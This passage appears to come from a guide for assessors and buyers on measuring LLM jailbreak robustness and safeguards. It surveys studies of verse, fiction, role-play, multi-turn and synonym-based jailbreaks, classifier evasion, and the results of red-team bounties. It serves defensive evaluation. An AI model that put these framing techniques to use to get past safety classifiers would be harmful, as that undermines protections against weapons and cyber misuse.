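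On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, GPT-5 to two and GPT-5 nano to none.

Since a few handwritten poems might not be typical, the researchers also had a model turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a public safety benchmark into verse, using one fixed set of instructions. The share of unsafe responses rose from 8.08% for the prose prompts to 43.07% for the verse.

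| Provider | Unsafe answers to prose | Unsafe answers to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% |

Google's and OpenAI's models differed by about seven percentage points in how often they gave unsafe answers to prompts in prose, and by 57 points for prompts in verse. A buyer who compared them on prose alone would have missed most of the difference. Tests that convert prompts to verse automatically may also understate what a careful writer can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 9.69% of the converted prompts and 45% of the hand-written poems, although the two sets also covered different subjects.

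The hand-written set is so small that each poem moves a model's score by five percentage points, and its published results include no prose versions for comparison. The 1,200 converted prompts are stronger evidence that verse itself makes the difference. The researchers counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe and did not measure whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm. They also left out the extra filters a business might put around a model. The paper's text and tables disagree in places. For example, Anthropic's Claude models score 45% to 55% on the hand-written poems in the text but 10% to 45% in the table. The study was still a preprint without peer review when *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) discussed it in December 2025. The Indian Express wrote that the poems tricked 31 systems, but the paper lists 25,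 and the poems did not work on all of them.

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) tested another literary framing in a follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, and got unsafe answers 71.3% of the time across 26 models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did worse than they had against verse.

Members of the same group then studied why verse works, using one open model, Qwen3-14B (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*). The model gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of harmful prompts in prose and 46.92% in verse. The researchers removed poetic features such as rhyme and metaphor from a sample of poems, one at a time and in combination, and added them to prose. No single feature explained the effect. Adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but the cause was vocabulary, because the researchers had to replace typical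 warning words with synonyms to make the lines rhyme. The model's internal patterns distinguished verse from prose almost perfectly but predicted unsafe answers much less well. The experiment covered only one mid-sized model and few poems, but it gives assessors a simple extra check, which is to reword some harmful requests without the obvious alarming terms and see whether the model still refuses.

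### Checking that the groups are complete

Xu and colleagues sort jailbreaks by mechanism into seven types, all of which fit within the four groups. Human-designed strategies fall under role-play and false context. Small edits to the text, and attacks on specific gaps such as weak handling of some languages, fall under unusual style, language or encoding. Multi-round attacks are gradual escalation. The other three types are forms of automated search that use a model's internal signals, have another language model write the prompts, or mutate a stock of templates.

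Xu and colleagues deliberately leave out attackers who can fine-tune the model, influence its training data or write the beginning of its answer. The last ability matters for downloadable models and for any programming interface that lets customers start the model's reply, since Qi and colleagues showed that the opening strongly influences the rest of the reply. None of the seven types is specific to images or sound, so a product that accepts them needs separate tests for those inputs. Jaiswal and colleagues add a useful variation, the long prompt that hides its purpose in pages of story or reasoning. On ten small open models, lightweight filters stopped simple attacks, but these long prompts consistently got past them.

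The table below groups the 13 attacks and gives the highest success rate any attack in each group achieved against each of five models.

| Group (number of attacks) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and false context (4) | 83% | 68.5% | 79.5% | 33.5% | 81% |
| Unusual style, language or encoding (4) | 68.5% | 3.5% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 73.5% |
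| Gradual escalation (1) | 70% | 53% | 35.5% | 25% | 64.5% |
| Automated search (4) | 95% | 19.5% | 18.5% | 64% | 95% |

These models are now old, and groups with more attacks had more chances to score highly. Still, a tester who used only automated search would have rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet far safer than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and one who used only false context would have concluded the opposite. The same caution applies to current products, such as GPT-6 Astra. Automated attackers wrote the prompts behind OpenAI's 98.2% figure for that model, so a buyer should ask how varied the prompts were and whether people also tried their own framings.

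### Matching the tests to the threat

Which groups of jailbreaks deserve the most testing depends on the attacker's access and patience. Visitors to a shop's public chatbot will mostly try role-play, false claims and prompts found online. The shop should test these in every language its customers use, then check a few unusual formats. If it limits conversation length, it can spend less time on escalation. Automated search matters less when each visitor can send only a few messages, unless the chatbot is built on an open model. In that case, an attacker can download the same weights, search on their own computer for as long as they like, and then send the shop's chatbot a single message.

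A developer whose model could help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack faces people who will spend weeks trying to jailbreak it. The developer needs to test all four groups of jailbreaks and combinations of them, using testers who adjust their prompts after each failure. Testers of the company assistant that reads mail can disguise the harmless instructions they plant in the same ways, for example by writing them in another language or burying them in a long document.

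For a downloaded model, refusals offer little protection against whoever holds the weights, because freely available tools can easily remove the refusals. Jailbreak tests are still worthwhile if the buyer plans to offer the model to others, and they should then cover the complete service as well as the bare model. Wei and colleagues warned that a weaker filter may not understand an encoding that the main model reads easily.

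A test set made up only of plain harmful requests in English prose is too narrow. The verse study found models that rarely failed on such requests but failed badly on requests in another style. Tests built only from attacks that the developer has already trained against are also too narrow. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one of their other methods succeeded. Claude also refused a harmless question when it came with the same role-play. Each style of attack in a test set should therefore have harmless counterparts, or the assessor may mistake a general refusal of fiction for good judgement.

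Tests should vary the subjects of harmful requests as much as the styles of jailbreak. In the verse study, the poem asking for help with psychological abuse succeeded on 24% of models, while two of the poems about cyberattacks succeeded on 84%. A bank that tested only for abusive content could miss the requests its own attackers are most likely to make. It should choose subjects from its threat model and test each one with several groups of jailbreaks. It should also keep some prompts hidden from the developer for a final check after any fixes.

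## Measuring how often jailbreaks succeed

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants. The rate depends on which harmful requests the testers chose, how many attempts they allowed and who judged the answers, so one supplier's 5% may not be comparable with another's 10%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer come from comparing unlike things or from poor measurements.

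Even the counting varies. Many studies report the share of requests that succeeded at least once, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) do in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ s(i)

Here n is the number of requests, and s(i) is 1 if the judge accepts at least one answer to request i and 0 if it accepts none. If a tester sends 50 requests ten times each and five requests succeed once each, the attack has succeeded on 1% of attempts but 10% of requests. A supplier could honestly report either figure.

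### The requests

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that some widely used sets of harmful requests were badly made. In AdvBench, a popular set written by a language model, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. Another set includes a question about marijuana edibles that GPT-4 answered without a jailbreak, which inflates the success rate. A third set includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model should not have, so a judge can only score whatever the model invents.

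Souly and colleagues built a replacement called StrongREJECT, with 313 requests in six categories that the major developers all prohibit. The leading models of the time refused every request when asked plainly. A person with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour, which makes the answers easy to check. For the same reason, a model that answers these requests reveals little that a patient searcher couldn't find, so assessing weapons risks requires harder requests and expert judges.

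The size of the set limits how precise the result can be. For a success rate p measured on n requests, the margin of error is roughly

z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is 1.64 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. With 313 requests, the margin at 90% confidence is at most 4.6 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench with the duplicates removed, and at that size the margin can reach nearly 12 points.

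### The judge

Early studies often counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, so even a nonsensical answer could count. One 2023 study claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

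They then measured how far the scores of nine automatic judges differed from human scores. Five hired raters scored 1,361 answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and the researchers compared the median human score with each judge's score. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | Average difference from the human score |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| Language model asked whether the answer was a refusal | +0.35 |
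| Language model rating how far the answer broke the rules | +0.15 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT with written criteria | +0.01 |

The phrase search also ranked jailbreaks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the methods it rated highest tended to be less useful. Souly and colleagues were testing their own judge, which calls for some caution, but the HarmBench classifier, which another group built, was on average about as close to the human scores as their judge was.

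The StrongREJECT judge first decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but contains nothing specific or convincing. This matters because jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse as well as more compliant.

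Testers now commonly have a language model judge whether a jailbreak succeeded, using written criteria that can differ between studies. Jaiswal and colleagues counted partial help as a success even when it followed a refusal, recorded silent non-answers separately, and had people check a sample of the verdicts. Xu and colleagues show the judge the original request instead of the disguised version, since the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted.

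A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend on how the answers are scored. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. An attack that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a phrase search, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a language model using the StrongREJECT criteria. It ranked first among the eight attacks under the phrase search and last under the language model. For one model, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English.

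Replacing a lenient judge with a strict one doesn't solve the problem, because a judge that is stricter on one attack can be more lenient on another. An attack based on nested fiction had a 0% success rate when the classifier was the judge and 37.3% when the language model was. Nguyen and colleagues did not check their judges against independent human labels, so their figures can't establish which judge is right.

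### The number of attempts

Suppose testers make 300 attempts on a chatbot and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible is the one at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If 300 jailbreak attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. It may be far lower, but 300 attempts are too few to show that. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). In general, a test with no successful jailbreaks can't rule out that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did would very likely succeed. To show with the same confidence that 300 attempts have at most a 5% chance of success, the testers would need about 17,500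 attempts, all of them unsuccessful.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers who learn from each refusal are more likely to succeed on later attempts, so the formula understates their chances. If account monitoring leads the developer to close the account after 20 attempts, a 1% success rate per attempt gives the attacker only an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. Requests also differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 1% could mean that one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, in which case repeating one of the 99 would not help.

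Tests are also weaker when attempts aren't independent. If the 300 attempts were ten near-copies of each of 30 prompts, and the copies always succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 trials. Zero successes would then be compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks and those mistakes are independent, then with 100 attempts per request, about 63% of requests will look like successes even if every answer was harmless.

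Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, 100 times each to Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023, using the default amount of randomness in a popular program for running such models. With one answer per request, none of the three judges found a success. With 100 answers per request, the phrase search found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% and the language model for 50%. One researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. The model is small and old, so newer commercial models may do better, but a tester can easily repeat the test on them. The experiment also gives a fair baseline, because an attack that gets 100 attempts should succeed more often than the plain request sent 100 times.

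Changing the number of attempts allowed can even reverse which attack succeeds more often. On another small model, an attack that repeatedly reworded requests succeeded on 64% of them, while the nested fiction, which had only one answer per request, succeeded on 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five answers per request, the success rate fell to 16% for rewording and rose to 66% for fiction. The change also gave the rewording attack fewer starting points, which may explain part of the reversal.

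### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Many safety tests send a model the same set of known attack prompts every time. This takes little effort and shows whether an update has reopened an old weakness, but it can underestimate how often attackers succeed with new prompts.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how large the difference can be. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used adaptive attacks, designed or adjusted for each defence, which they developed through automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

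The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, the rate rose from a reported 2% on a fixed test to 96%. The automated attack succeeded 71% of the time against one detector and 76% of the time against another defence, and the latter figure rose to 95% when the researchers used full knowledge of how that defence worked. On a subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case.

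The detectors also blocked more harmless inputs than the other defences did. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would have blocked many more genuine messages.

Only two of the 12 defences mainly targeted jailbreaks, and most of the others targeted prompt injection. The researchers kept each defence's original test, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. They deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power, so the results show whether a defence can fail but not how much effort that takes. The hours that experts need to break a guarded system are measured separately. Still, a near-zero rate on a fixed test should give a buyer little confidence on its own. Nasr and colleagues point out that even a strong test cannot prove a defence secure, so the value of a clean result depends on how hard the testers tried.

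### Longer conversations

A single-turn test sends one prompt and judges one answer. In a multi-turn test, the attacker can respond to refusals, split a task into parts or escalate gradually. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared the two for Cisco, a networking company that also sells security tools for AI. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 proprietary models, counting one model's two settings separately, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows nine of the 15 models.

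| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

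Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 failed about equally often on single prompts, but in conversations GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5. Nova 2 Lite did poorly on single prompts, yet it had the lowest failure rate in conversations of all 15 models. Conley and Chang suggest reviewing any model whose single-prompt and conversation rates differ by more than 15 points, which would have flagged eight of the 15.

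The Amazon results are also a reason not to attribute the whole difference to conversation length. The two tests used different sets of attacks. Cisco chose prompts partly because they worked well, so the rates do not predict how often ordinary use goes wrong. The margins of error may also be too narrow, because each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks on average, spread over only about 97 conversations. The 95% margin for GPT-5.4 is about 4 points if the attacks are independent, but nearly 9 if all the attacks within a conversation succeed or fail together.

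Cisco tested the models without the filters and instructions that products add, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Cisco also tested only attacks, so a model could achieve a low attack success rate partly by refusing too many requests. Cisco nevertheless concludes that none of the 15 models was safe against persistent attackers.

Other studies have also found that multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single-turn ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in Cisco's earlier study of eight models with downloadable weights, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn attacks, with a maximum rate of 92.78%. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites separate work in which human testers using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of single-prompt attacks below 10%.

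The extra success of multi-turn attacks may come from only a few techniques. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could make AI agents send payments that the rules did not permit. Forged receipts worked in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts, but longer conversations made little difference to the other techniques. A single multi-turn average would have hidden this difference. The right fix for forged receipts is probably to check receipts outside the model. Averages also hid differences between models in Conley and Chang's results. Average success rates for five conversational strategies ranged only from 20% to 30%, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

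### The same model under different conditions

In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks against Grok 4.1 Fast. Someone using a product built on the model might never know whether its operator turned reasoning on.

Ordinary instructions can affect a jailbreak's success as much. Businesses usually give a model a system prompt, standing instructions that set its role and tone. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack prompt fixed and changed only the system prompt. They tested five personality descriptions, none intended to affect safety, on seven small open models with three kinds of attack. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than with no system prompt.

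One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 2% of requests without a system prompt and on 58% when the prompt described a conscientious character. In another combination, the rate fell from 54% to 2%. The effect was hard to predict, since the same personality could make one attack more successful and hardly affect another. Role prompts that people had shared online also changed the results. Where the success rate was normally 14%, a philosophy-tutor prompt raised it by 50 percentage points and a performance-engineer prompt lowered it by 10.

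Park and colleagues propose a simple measure of stability:

SSI = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rates)

For Llama-2-7B, the attack's success rates across the six conditions were 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%. Their average is 24% and their standard deviation is 20 points, or 0.2, so the SSI is 0.6. A value near 1 means the rate hardly changes across conditions. A model with a high SSI can still be unsafe. Mistral-7B scored 0.95, but the attack succeeded at least 92% of the time in every condition.

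The models were small and mostly old, and with only 50 requests, each one changes the success rate by two percentage points. The main experiment also used only harmful requests, so it did not test whether a system prompt that lowered the success rate also made the model refuse harmless questions. The results are still a good reason to test a product with its own instructions and to retest when they change. If the shop from the threat model rewrites its chatbot's instructions for a holiday sale, its old test results may no longer apply.

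### Harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluations need to report, alongside every success rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block or refuse (the false positive rate).

In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra was far harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused about 110 more of every 10,000 benign questions. Most buyers would accept that increase, though a biology teaching service might want to see which questions Astra refused. Any filters around a model add further false positives.

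Small tests can also underestimate how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. If a safeguard blocks none of 300 harmless requests, its false-positive rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 1,000 wrongly blocked requests a day for a service that receives 100,000 harmless ones.

### What a usable test report states

A test report should give enough detail for another team to repeat the test and for a buyer to compare the report with a rival's. The entries below are invented examples for the shop's chatbot.

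| What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, test date, the shop's own instructions, reasoning setting, all filters on |
| Requests | 200 harmful requests about fraud, harassment and malware, in English and Spanish; the developer had not seen them |
| Attackers | Two people and one automated tool; 60 hours; they knew the filters' rules and adapted after refusals |
| Attempts | 20 per request, half of them single prompts and half conversations of up to ten messages |
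| Judge | Success means specific, usable help; a language model scored every answer; people rescored 300 and disagreed on nine |
| Result | 14 of 200 requests succeeded at least once (7%, ±3.5 points at 95% confidence); 31 of 4,000 attempts (0.8%) |
| Baseline | The same requests without a jailbreak, 20 times each: 2 of 200 succeeded |
| Breakdown | 12 of the 14 requests succeeded only in conversations, nine of them through role-play |
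| Other conditions | The same attacks under three other sets of instructions: 4% to 12% of requests |
| Harmless requests | 18 of 1,000 blocked (1.8%, ±0.8 points), including 200 in the same styles as the attacks |

The testers should also keep all the answers and restrict access to them, because some will be harmful. A buyer who doubts the judge can then have the answers scored again under a stricter or looser rule without repeating the attacks.

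## Adding classifiers, monitoring and access limits

If a model fails too many of these tests, its developer can give it more refusal training, add classifiers, monitor accounts and limit access. Each measure also hinders some honest users, so a buyer should ask how much harm it prevents and how much legitimate work it blocks.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built classifiers against universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team first wrote a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, separate from the document that sets out Claude's general values. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. Without the permitted entries, the classifier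 would block far too much ordinary chemistry. A shorter account on Anthropic's website, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas.

A model without refusal training then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The team had these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invented new attacks, some spread over several messages, and contractors supplied harmless questions. If a new threat appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

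Two language models learned from this material. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and decides whether to block it. It also learned to block prompts that ask for an answer in some private code, because the output classifier might not understand such an answer. The output classifier works while the answer is still appearing. After every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if that estimate passes a threshold. Its training minimises

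L = λ × N + Σ B(y, p(t))

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p(t) is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. B is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y, and the sum runs over every token. N is the ordinary penalty for mispredicting the next token. The team kept it, with weight λ, to steady the training. During training, the team gradually replaced p(t) with the highest estimate so far, which is closer to how the classifier works in a product, where a single high estimate ends the answer.

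### The first red-team results

Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to break a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained one, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all the reports that person submitted.

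The prototype was not usable as a product, however, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Some of the better attacks also relied more on the grading than on any weakness in the classifiers. Participants reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, or got very long answers that scored points through length. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this error, so an assessor should test the assembled product.

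Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts with different safeguards switched on. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training. This rate was probably low because so many of the prompts had drifted from the original question. Refusal training reduced it only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

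The team then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The prompts were fixed, so the test did not measure how well the classifiers hold up against people who adapt to them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is few enough to be chance. Chemistry questions were affected more than average. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

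From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude guarded by its new classifiers. Participants had to get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in order. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One used a universal jailbreak and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

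Two conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also neither updated the classifiers during the week nor acted against people who repeatedly triggered them, though it could do both in a live product. However, a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week. The classifiers made a universal jailbreak hard to find, but a few hundred motivated people still found one within days.

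### Reading the question and the answer together

The separate classifiers checked the prompt and the answer in isolation, so an attacker could split the harmful meaning between the two until neither looked harmful by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. Anthropic's testers found fewer serious jailbreaks with this design, but the safeguards cost 50% more to run.

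The rest of the paper is largely about getting that cost down. In a two-stage system, a small classifier reads everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. The small classifier can afford to be suspicious because it only refers conversations and never refuses them. The final version uses an even cheaper first stage, called a linear probe. A probe is a weighted sum of the activations that the guarded model computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing to run. It watched all the traffic and referred about 5.5% of it to a classifier, and the system then combined the two scores:

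z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Running cost (first row = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
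| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less to run, but it is less certain that it is harder to jailbreak, because the last row is based on a single jailbreak. If the final system were no better than the first, a result this favourable would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounties between rounds. Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing the final system, no red teamer found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail.

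Such a result depends on who is trying to break the system. According to a footnote in the paper, participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the plain two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### How long an expert needs

Developers should not expect safeguards to stop every attack. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails there is some prompt that defeats them, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). The proof does not help anyone find that prompt. Vassilev aims to make finding one take more resources than attackers have, so safeguards should be measured by the resources needed to defeat them.

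The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well safeguards hold by how much working time its own red team needs to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For one unnamed model, an expert used a publicly known weakness to produce a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in 10 minutes. For another, released six months later, this took more than seven hours and a new method.

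The institute has since tried to jailbreak newer models into helping with cyberattacks. Jailbreaking GPT-5.5 took six hours, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version, The Decoder reports. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation, writes that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning inside information about the safeguards that an ordinary attacker would lack.

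| Model | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the testers had different subjects and different amounts of inside help. The institute's six or seven hours also can't be compared with the 1,736 hours in Anthropic's programme. Anthropic added up the time of many people of mixed skill, most of whom found nothing, while the institute timed specialists who succeeded. The two also define success differently.

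The time needed to jailbreak a single model can vary widely by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025). He also reported a wide gap between developers, with about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others'. Developers put most of their effort into a few subjects, so a buyer worried about fraud or harassment learns little from a strong result in biology.

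A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much work a developer has put into them.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Developers usually respond to such findings by fixing the weakness and testing again. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies said in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and retests. OpenAI also searches for universal jailbreaks automatically,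 and used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to do so for GPT-5.6. This search helps more against attacks similar to those it finds than against methods nobody at the company has thought of.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI security non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would pay to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. FAR.AI broke publicly known jailbreaks into building blocks and used software to recombine them. The estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI could say only that finding one would cost more than about $14,200. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts on each model, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold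 Gap* (2026). On Grok 4.5, the guided combinations produced 385 universal jailbreaks and the random ones produced 63.

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every combination that FAR.AI tried, in the same month that OpenAI's documentation recorded universal jailbreaks by the institute's experts. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI worked from outside with known techniques and deliberately held some back, while the institute's experts had inside information and time to invent new techniques. OpenAI may also have fixed some of the weaknesses in between. For a buyer, the FAR.AI result is most useful as a minimum standard. A model that a $58 search can jailbreak is unfit for any use in which a jailbreak could do serious harm, but an expert may still jailbreak a model that passes.

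Expert time also measures only the first success, and reusing a jailbreak takes far less effort. Seven hours of work would hardly stop a determined group, but it becomes a real obstacle if the developer closes the account during that time, or notices the new method soon afterwards and blocks it.

### When two layers miss the same thing

Developers defend the use of several imperfect safeguards by saying that one will catch what another misses. How far that is true depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. Suppose a developer has two layers, each of which misses 5% of harmful requests. The chance that a harmful request gets past both is

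P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, a miss by the first doesn't change the chance of a miss by the second. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one request in 400. If both fail on exactly the same inputs, together they still miss 5%, and the second layer adds expense and false positives but no protection. Most pairs will fall somewhere between. If the second layer misses 40% of what gets past the first, the pair misses 2%.

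A buyer therefore can't work out how strong the combination is from two miss rates reported separately. The developer has to run both layers on the same harmful requests and count those that get past both. Sharma and colleagues did something like this when they switched their layers on one at a time. The input classifier let 2% of the replayed prompts succeed, and the output classifier's miss rate on those was about 25%.

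Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap more directly by comparing how different classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. Two external classifiers, one small and one larger, were both fine-tuned language models, and they agreed with each other more than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. The linear probe agreed less with the larger classifier than the smaller classifier did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though one of those classifiers needed far more computation than the probe. The probe was trained on largely the same examples, but it used the guarded model's internal activations instead of the text. Layers that use different evidence are therefore probably more effective than two versions of the same filter.

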